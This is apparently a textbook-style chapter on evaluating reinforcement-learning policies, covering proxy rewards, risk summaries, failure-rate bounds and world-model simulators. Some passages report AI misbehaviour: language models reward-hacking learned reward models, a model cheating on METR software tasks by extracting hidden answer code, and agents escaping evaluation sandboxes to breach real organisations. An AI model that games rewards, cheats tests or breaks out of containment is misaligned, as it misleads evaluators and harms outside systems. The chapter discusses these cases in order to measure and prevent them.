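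Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer path further from the edge. Although Q-learning has found the optimal path, it earns less than SARSA in training because its random moves sometimes take it over the edge. 10% of moves are random, and one random move in four is towards the cliff, so the chance of falling is 2.5% at each square along the edge and about 22% over ten squares.

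How well an agent performs after training depends on the conditions it runs in. With exploration switched off, the Q-learning agent never falls and does better than the SARSA agent, so its training rewards understated its performance. But if the floor is slippery and the agent sometimes slides sideways, Q-learning's value estimates are too high, because it learned them on a floor where every step went as intended. If the agent slips often enough, SARSA's longer path is better.

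An agent's score can also depend on where it starts. In the Atari experiments, DQN's median score was 93.5% when games began in the usual way. It was 47.5% when they began from positions a human expert had reached, although those games also ran for up to 30 minutes instead of 5.

### Optimising against a learned reward

So far, the agent has trained on the reward its developers intended. When developers train a language model to give helpful answers, they can't ask people to judge every answer, so they train a reward model to predict people's judgements and use its scores as the reward. These scores are a proxy for what the developers want. They may be accurate for ordinary answers, but training favours whichever answers score highest, including any that the reward model overrates.

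*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is right about A and B, which make up 98% of the answers, but it overrates C. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation. The averages then change as follows:

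| β | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, A replaces B, and the average proxy score and average true quality both rise. Later, C replaces A, and true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. The same happened when, instead of training the policy, they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. They could also use the proxy model's size to predict the highest gold score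 a run would reach. But this relied on having the gold score, so a developer with only a proxy cannot plot the same curve.

Recent experiments show how large the gap can become. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but the decline is clear on a set of 320 examples, where accuracy was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. On that set, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The trained model's answers were also longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed.

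As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, whether an imperfect proxy causes a decline depends on whether it overrates the particular behaviour that training favours.

### Optimising inside a learned world model

The same problem arises when an agent trains inside a world model, a learned model that replaces the real environment by predicting what follows each action. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy this way for a battle game with ten heroes. The world model predicted the number of fallen towers well on the games used to build it, but predicted 1.79 times the real number on the trained policy's own games. The researchers fixed the error by repeatedly retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games.

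*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging task, in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. It suggests that the errors stayed small because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a world model that ranks policies usefully may still be unsafe to optimise against, because the policy may exploit the model's errors.

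### Fresh data and an independent measure

To remove selection bias, a team can test the chosen policy again on data that played no part in choosing it. In the example with 20 policies, another 100 episodes would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's success rate. But if that policy fails and the team trains a new one, testing the new policy on the same data brings the bias back, because the team is now using that data to choose a policy. For this reason, Radi and colleagues collect new data for every round of testing, and they train on only 20 of every 300 recorded runs so that they can use the rest for testing.

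New data don't help if the measure still has the same errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the common practice of fitting a predictive model to past decisions, using it to find a better policy, and then estimating that policy's benefit with the same model or a similar one. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, 53 estimated the gains with a predictive model.

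To test the method, Bastani and colleagues ran a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no policy could raise employment above its level under random assignment. The method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee assignment had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those studies' gains may still be real, and one of the research teams has since established gains without using a predictive model.

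Many researchers try to avoid the problem by fitting one model to choose the policy and a second, on separate data, to evaluate it. This works if the models' errors are independent, but two models of the same kind often make the same mistakes. Suppose both pull their estimates for rarely tried actions towards the overall average, which is 5. In some state, the usual action is worth 4 and a rarely tried one is worth 0. The first model estimates that the rare action is worth nearly 5, so the policy chooses it. The second model makes the same error, so it also estimates the policy's value in that state at nearly 5, when the true value is 0.

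The final test therefore needs a measure that the policy was not optimised against. For a language model, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. For a robot, *Physical AI* (2026) calls for independent physical trials. The measure must also cover the failure that matters. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. A test that recorded only success would not have detected that increase.

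Such measures are expensive, which is often why developers used a proxy. If about half of a model's answers are acceptable, people would have to judge 2,500 of them to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. These measures are still needed even if developers update the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining it on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

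## Deciding what to measure before deployment

To define the value J(π), someone has to fix the policy, the situations it starts in, the length of a run and how each run is scored. To decide about deployment, they also need a way to summarise the scores of many runs and something to compare the summary with. Suppose the delivery robot's owner can put up with it getting stuck 20 times in a thousand trips. A complete question could be whether the robot, running this month's software with exploration switched off and starting from the depot, will get stuck fewer than 20 times in its next thousand trips. With "always short", it would get stuck about 100 times, so the answer is no.

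### The policy that will actually run

Everything that influences the choice of action is part of the policy. For an agent built on a language model, this includes the trained weights, the scaffold (the surrounding program that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands) and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with one scaffold per benchmark, and warns that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results. Even with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it, agents that could solve a task often failed in at least one of the five runs. A developer therefore needs to freeze the weights and test with the settings, tools and instructions that users will get.

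People can be part of the policy as well. When a programmer reviews every change a coding assistant suggests, many of its mistakes never take effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

Self-driving cars have the same complication. California requires companies to report how far their test cars drive per disengagement, which is when the system switches off or the safety driver takes over. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that disengagements often prevent collisions. A nervous safety driver can therefore lower a car's miles per disengagement and raise its miles per collision, so neither figure estimates how the car would do without a safety driver.

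### Situations and length of run

In the first robot example, the same policy had a value of 10 or 9.55, depending on how often the robot started out stuck. The mix of tasks matters in the same way for a coding agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of small fixes and 40% of large changes. It scores 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but it succeeds 89.5% of the time for users who ask for small fixes nine times out of ten. The test score is correct for the test's mix of tasks, but it doesn't predict the success rate for those users.

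The length of a run matters most for harms that are serious even if they happen only once. With "always short", the chance of getting stuck at least once rises from 10% on one trip to more than 99% over 50 trips. A failure probability can't be interpreted without the period it covers, such as a trip or a year.

Discounting can also effectively shorten a run, even when nobody intends it, because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 20 that arrives 50 steps into the run lowers the return by only 0.10. Discounting this heavily may be a sensible way to make training easier, but few owners would consider an accident 200 times less important because it happens later. Knox and colleagues compared driving rewards without any discount for this reason, although nearly all the papers they examined used one in training.

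### The outcome scored

If the robot loses 20 points each time it gets stuck, twice the call-out fee in the earlier example, an average short trip earns 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 0. The value of "always short" then falls from 17.19 to 0, while "always long" is still worth 10. The robot makes the same trips as before, and only the scoring has changed. The two policies are equally good when the penalty is about 8.4 points, so the owner needs to know whether a rescue really costs more or less than that, which no number of test trips can show.

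Published reward functions often get this kind of trade-off wrong. Knox and colleagues could calculate total rewards for the reward functions in nine papers on reinforcement learning for driving. In seven of them, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. For example, if parking scores 0, a successful trip 1 and a crash −9, driving has the higher expected score as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Lowering that threshold to one trip in a million would require a crash score of about −1,000,000.

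Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still be judged acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Estimating the expected return accurately would not have prevented this problem, because a car too dangerous for anyone to ride in could still have an acceptable return.

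Scoring can matter just as much when there are no points to assign, only successes and failures. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It wanted to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

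| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The interval for the usual rule accounts for the limited number of tasks and attempts but not for uncertainty about how to score them, and both other estimates lie outside it. The best rule depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about an agent that breaks rules to reach its goal should instead measure how often it cheats. This model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect that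 rate, so it too depends on the exact policy and situations.

### What to compare it with

A value of 0 for the short route is no worse than leaving the robot parked, which also earns 0. With a charge of 15 instead of 20, "always short" is worth 4.30, so it should replace a robot that stands idle but not one that already drives the long route.

If there is an absolute limit, such as the hospital's one harmful dose in a thousand, a new policy must meet it as well as beat the baseline policy, the one now in use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a restricted pilot. If the team sets these levels after seeing the results, it can choose ones that the policy already meets.

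### Is the average the right summary?

Every comparison so far has used an average. A common objection is that expected return is the wrong measure of safety, because a high average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose policy A always returns 10, while policy B returns 11 except in one run in a thousand, when it returns −989. Both have an expected return of 10.

Testing may not reveal the difference. In 500 runs of B, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. In that case, the tester would record 500 returns of 11 and conclude that B is better than A.

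A defender of expected return can answer that the −989 should already reflect how bad the disaster is. If the owner prefers A, the disaster should have a lower score, which would bring B's average below 10. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company that reasons this way. The company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so its car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles.

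This answer is correct in principle, but it requires someone to assign an accurate penalty to a disaster, and the driving rewards show how wrong that penalty can be. Averaging also lets enough small gains outweigh a large harm. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe violation (weight 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a mild violation (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks. They therefore also report violation rates and severity separately, and leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

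### Measures that look at the worst runs

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst runs. If q(u) is the return that a fraction u of runs do not exceed, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where α is the fraction of runs to look at. For B with α = 1%, a tenth of those worst runs return −989 and the rest return 11, which gives an average of −89. With α = 5% the average is −9, and with α = 100% CVaR is just the ordinary mean.

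| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 10 | 11 |
| 1% quantile, q(0.01) | 10 | 11 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | −89 |
| Probability of disaster | 0 | 0.001 |

The 1% quantile, also called the value at risk, makes B look safer than A because the disaster happens in fewer than one in a hundred runs. A quantile marks where the worst runs begin but doesn't measure how bad they are. CVaR is useful in medical treatment, for example, where *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes limiting the CVaR of side effects to control rare but severe harms.

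Another approach is to measure harm separately from the reward and limit it. The designers define a cost, such as 1 each time the robot gets stuck, and require its expected total to stay below a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. The designers don't have to decide how many parcels a rescue is worth, though they still have to choose the threshold.

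A limit on expected cost restricts only the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and going right, which ends the run. If expected damage may not exceed 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its expected damage is exactly 5, but one run in six does no damage and about 13% of runs do more than 10 units.

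Haroon and Fleming (2026) use both meanings of "safe" in *Certified Safety Curation*. They call a run unsafe if its cost exceeds the budget and a policy safe if its expected cost is within the budget, so a safe policy can produce many unsafe runs.

To limit the proportion of bad runs directly, we can use the violation probability, the chance that the policy enters an unsafe state at least once during a run. Wachi and colleagues show that it can't be higher than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. The reverse isn't true, because one run can include many visits. A robot that gets stuck once in every run and a robot that gets stuck ten times in one run out of ten both average one incident per run, but their violation probabilities are 100% and 10%.

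The strictest version requires the policy to stay within its limit with probability 1. Test runs alone can't establish this, because a policy with a small chance of violating the limit could still complete any finite number of runs without doing so.

### Estimating the whole distribution of returns

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) showed that one method can estimate all of these summaries, even with data from a different policy. The method first estimates the whole distribution of returns, then calculates the summaries from it.

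Let F(x) be the probability that the target policy's return is at most x. From n recorded runs with returns Gᵢ, the estimate is

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[Gᵢ ≤ x],

where the bracket counts 1 if the return is at most x and 0 otherwise. The importance weight wᵢ is how much likelier run i is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy that produced it.

For example, suppose a robot makes 1,000 single trips, choosing each route by coin toss, with the penalty of 20 in force. The log contains 500 long trips with a return of 1, 450 safe short trips with a return of 2, and 50 short trips where the robot got stuck, with a return of −18. The target policy is "always short", so long trips get weight 0 and short trips get weight 2. The estimated chance of a return of −18 is 50 × 2/1000 = 10%, and the estimated chance of a return of 2 is 90%. The estimated mean return is therefore 0, and the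 estimated average over the worst fifth of trips is −8.

To bound the error, Chandak and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for F at several values of x. Since F never falls as x rises, these intervals confine the whole curve to a band. The band's upper edge puts as much probability as possible on low returns, so its mean, quantiles and CVaR are lower bounds on the true ones. All the bounds hold simultaneously with the stated probability, so a team can examine several summaries without weakening the guarantee.

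The method needs coverage and known action probabilities for the behaviour policy, and its variance can grow exponentially with the length of a run. In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, the bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data to become tight than the bounds on the median. For problems with many steps, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, no method can improve on importance weighting's estimate of the distribution by more than a constant factor.

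### The estimation problem remains

The objection to expected return is a good reason to choose another summary, but policy evaluation is still needed. Expected cost is a policy value with cost in place of reward. The probability of a violation is also a policy value, if the return is 1 for a run with a violation and 0 for any other. Uesato and colleagues define failure probability this way, as an expected outcome over the agent's starting situations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express limits on expected cost and on collision probability as expectations over runs of the policy, although the two limits are not equivalent. CVaR and quantiles also describe the returns of one fixed policy.

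A better summary can't make up for missing data, either. If 500 runs of B happen to contain no disaster, the estimated CVaR is 11, the same as the estimated mean. Detecting disasters this rare takes longer tests or methods designed to find failures.

A summary also cannot include a harm that nobody scored. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress but ignores the passengers, so a policy can brake and accelerate violently without lowering its score. The mean, CVaR and violation probability are all calculated from the same scores, so none of them would reflect the passengers' discomfort. They also leave out situations missing from the test, and how a language model behaves in deployment if it recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

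Sometimes people can recognise harm but can't write a formula for it. Haroon and Fleming ask them only to judge which of two short clips looks safer and whether each of 200 whole runs went over its budget. Haroon and Fleming then use these answers to select runs to train on, with a statistical guarantee on the proportion of those runs that are unsafe. The guarantee covers only the training data, so they still have to run the resulting policy to measure its cost.

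A team can rescore old runs for a harm it initially overlooked only if it recorded the necessary information. For example, a team that logged only delivery times and battery levels for a year can't work out how often its robot blocked a wheelchair ramp.

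## Testing by running the policy, in the world and in simulation

The simplest way to estimate a policy's value is to run it repeatedly and average the returns, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. This needs no model of the environment, and coverage isn't a problem because the target policy produces its own data. The estimate is unbiased as long as the runs start in situations representative of deployment and don't influence one another.

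How far off it is likely to be depends on how much the return varies from run to run. If the return has standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of

SE = σ / √n.

Under "always short", the delivery robot's return from the depot averages 17.19, with a standard deviation of about 2.13. The robot's runs never end, but stopping each one after 100 steps changes its return by less than 0.001. The average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.21, so about 95% of such averages will be within 0.42 of the true value. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs.

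If each run either succeeds or fails, and fails with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)). The usual 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the observed failure rate. This works well when there are many successes and many failures, but not when failures are rare. After 20 runs with no failures, the estimates of p and of the standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only 0, which would mean that the policy can never fail.

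An exact binomial interval avoids this mistake. After k failures in n runs, its upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer, so a policy that fails more often than the upper limit would do this well with a probability below δ. A similar equation gives a lower limit, and a two-sided 95% interval uses δ = 0.025 for each.

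These intervals can be wide. If a robot succeeds in 19 trials out of 20, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 75% to 99.9%. Yet most robotics studies report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

### What a clean record shows

With no failures, the equation for the upper limit reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. Its solution is p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to ln(1/δ)/n when n is large. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. So if a policy doesn't fail in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

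After 300 clean runs, for example, the upper limit is 0.99%, so the data don't rule out a policy that fails about once in 100 runs. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to 1.57%, and three would raise it to 2.56%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are when people read the upper limit as an estimate. In a trial of 300 patients, a side effect that one patient experienced has an observed rate of 0.33%, while one that nobody experienced has an upper limit of 1%, but that doesn't mean the unobserved one is more likely.

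The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. The same questions apply to a robot that made 300 trips without setting off an alarm that detects only collisions.

We can use the rule in reverse to calculate how many trials a test needs. The delivery robot's owner wants it to get stuck on fewer than 2% of trips, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 149 trips without a failure. The hospital that tolerates one harmful dose in a thousand needs 2,995 doses without harm for the same confidence.

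Many good policies will fail such a test. A robot that gets stuck on 1% of trips, half the owner's limit, has only a 22% chance of completing all 149 trips without getting stuck. Even at 0.2%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The owner could instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. A test that allows one failure, for example, needs 236 trips.

### How many miles would a car have to drive?

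*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

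Even if no one dies, a self-driving car must go 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of going that far without a death. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the fatality rate takes far longer than showing that it's below a limit. With d deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√d times the rate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

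A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that size would probably belong to customers, so the policy would already be deployed. The cars would also have to drive all those miles with one version of the software, because an update produces a new policy.

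Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build one without extensive precautions, so the contributor studies how much test driving adds to the confidence that developers already have. This question is more realistic, and answering it may require fewer miles. But the answer depends on how well justified the developers' earlier confidence is, which the clean miles can't establish.

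### Stopping when the result looks good

All these limits assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose the delivery robot gets stuck on exactly 2% of trips, so it narrowly misses the owner's requirement. It has a 4.9% chance of completing a planned test of 149 trips without a failure, just within the 5% risk of error that the owner accepted.

If the tester starts a new batch of 149 trips whenever a batch contains a failure, and reports only the first clean batch, the chance of a false pass rises to 22% with up to five batches. A tester who keeps driving until the robot completes 149 clean trips in a row will always succeed eventually, after about 960 trips on average. The reported 149 trips would be real, but they would no longer support the 95% guarantee.

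The guarantee describes how often the method goes wrong over all the results it might produce. If the tester stops only when the results look good, the test tends to end during a run of good luck, because a run of bad luck makes the tester continue. This happens without any intention to mislead, for example when a team checks the results every evening and ends the test once the success rate reaches its target.

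The simplest remedy is to choose the number of trips beforehand and count every trip. The tester can also use intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops, though these are somewhat wider.

### Testing exposes the world to the policy

If the hospital's new dosing policy harms one patient in 100, a test will very probably reveal this within 300 doses, but only by harming someone. Self-driving cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause, on average, about three deaths in 275 million miles and 96 in 8.8 billion. The basic problem with using real runs as a safety test is that a worse policy does more harm during the test, and some failures are too serious to allow even once.

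Developers of AI agents usually try to contain the harm by testing in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems. That isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

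In these cases the evaluation itself caused the kind of damage that pre-deployment testing is meant to prevent. A team testing a capable agent therefore needs evidence that the sandbox will contain the agent before it has measured the agent's behavior. The team can reduce the risk by having another language model simulate the agent's tools, so that the agent's commands never reach a real system.

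Some safety tests are hard to run on real robots. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, give examples of what a household robot should know, such as not to put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor. Setting up real scenes to test this can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby. Even harmless tests are slow. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite an evaluation of a single robot model in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

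### How a world model tests a robot

In a conventional simulator, engineers build three-dimensional models of the robot and the objects around it, and a physics program calculates how they move. Building the models is laborious, and physics programs have trouble with cloth, liquids and people. A world model learns from recordings instead, and many recent ones produce their predictions as video. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "world model" for models that predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, not for any model that produces realistic video.

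Suppose we want to know how often a robot arm will manage to put a banana in a bowl. The test works like this:

1. The tester gives the policy an instruction and a set of starting images of the table from the robot's cameras.
2. The policy chooses its next movements, for example for the next second.
3. The world model generates the video that the cameras would record if the arm made those movements.
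4. The policy receives the generated images as if they came from the cameras, and chooses its next movements.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the run ends. A person or an automatic classifier then watches the video and decides whether the banana is in the bowl.

Repeating this from many starting images gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the success rate in the world model. More runs reduce the random error, but not the error caused by differences between the world model and the real world.

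Errors also build up, because the policy reacts to whatever the world model shows it. If the banana drifts two centimetres in the video, the arm reaches for the wrong place, and the world model must then generate the result of a movement the real robot would never have made. If a run consists of 25 short segments and the world model gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it gets the whole run right only about 60% of the time.

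Ma and colleagues compared seven video world models with real robot runs, using more than 324,000 simulated segments chained into runs of roughly 20 to 30 segments each. For evaluating policies, how faithfully a model followed the robot's actions over a long run mattered more than how realistic its video looked.

### What it means for a simulator to agree

Consider three policies and two imaginary simulators:

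| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 74% |

Simulator A ranks the policies correctly, and its estimates have a correlation of 1 with the real results, but every estimate is 30 points too low. Simulator B is off by only 6 points on average, but it ranks the wrong policy highest. A team choosing which policy to develop further should use A. If the question is whether policy 1 meets a minimum success rate of 75%, only B gives the right answer.

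Success rates also don't show whether a policy fails for the same reasons in the simulator as in reality. If the real robot drops the banana and the simulated one reaches for an apple, both runs count as failures. But an engineer who watched only the simulation would try to improve the robot's understanding of instructions when the problem is its grip.

### Gemini robots in generated video

Choromanski and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, adapted the company's Veo video generator to predict what four cameras around a two-armed robot would record. For eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, they compared its predictions with real trials in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were lower, so it resembled simulator A.

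They then edited images of the scenes to add things the policies hadn't seen in training, and rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For their strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an extra soft toy on the table would lower the success rate the least, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused trouble. When told to put a pink brush in the bowl, for example, the robot reached for a more familiar object, a banana.

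For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes where the danger depends on both the image and the instruction. In one, someone tells the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand is close to the block, and the simulated gripper touches the hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop that has scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

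This is good evidence that the simulator can find real dangers without putting anyone at risk. But the replications started from scenes where the simulator had predicted unsafe behaviour, so they don't show how often it predicts a safe run when the real robot would do harm. That error matters more than a false alarm when deciding whether to deploy. Each simulated run lasted only eight seconds, and the video sometimes contained mistakes, such as an object that appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The researchers recommend combining large-scale simulation with careful small-scale tests on real robots.

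### A closer match, but to another simulator

Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, report much better agreement on absolute success rates. They took eight policies for a robot arm and ran each from the same 300 starting positions, once in their world model and once in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. In LIBERO, the policies' success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. A publicly available video model adapted to the same tasks had an average gap of 8.3 points.

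A gap of 2.8 points is about as small as this test could detect, because a success rate near 60% has a standard error of 2.8 points after 300 runs. The comparison model's errors were largest for the best policies:

| Success rate in LIBERO | Comparison model's estimate |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

A team using that model would have ranked the best policy below the other two. This is a serious weakness, since teams usually need a simulator to choose among their strongest candidates.

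Davies and colleagues also trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate for the trained policy was 71.9%. A policy trained in a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors, which can lead to a large overestimate of its success rate. That didn't happen in this short training run, although it might in a longer one.

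All of these comparisons are between one simulator and another. LIBERO differs from reality, and a world model that reproduced it perfectly would reproduce those differences too. Davies and colleagues call this their most important limitation and say that PrimeSim is still unproven as a simulator for real robots.

### Simulators that miss the point of failure

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how policies fail. They tested seven world models, which did not include PrimeSim or the Veo simulator, and compared most of the results with those from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. They also compared RoboTwin runs with each other to see how much the results vary by chance.

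Even on success rates, the world models agreed poorly with RoboTwin. Repeating the RoboTwin runs gave an average correlation of 0.94 across five policies, but the best of the seven world models reached only 0.60, and two had negative correlations. Agreement about failures was weaker still. In a task where a robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. With one of the world models, these figures were 6% and 46%, so engineers relying on it would have focused on the wrong part of the task.

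Their most important test for safety looked at small changes to a scene that make a policy stop working. They searched RoboTwin for pairs of similar scenes where moving, turning or resizing an object changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 points. After choosing 60 pairs, they measured the success rates again with fresh runs to avoid selection bias. They then ran the same policies on those pairs in all seven world models.

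The world model understated the size of the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%). With so few runs, an accurate model would understate it by chance in about half the comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

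Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs for their large effects, so they are not typical scene changes, and the reference was again a simulator. But a safety test needs to find changes like these. The results also show that it isn't safe to treat a simulator's low success rates as a cautious estimate, because a world model can underestimate a policy in ordinary scenes and still miss the conditions in which the policy fails every time.

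### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester can measure a simulator's unknown errors by repeating some of the simulated runs in reality. Badithela and colleagues use this idea to estimate a robot's real success rate, with a confidence interval that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is.

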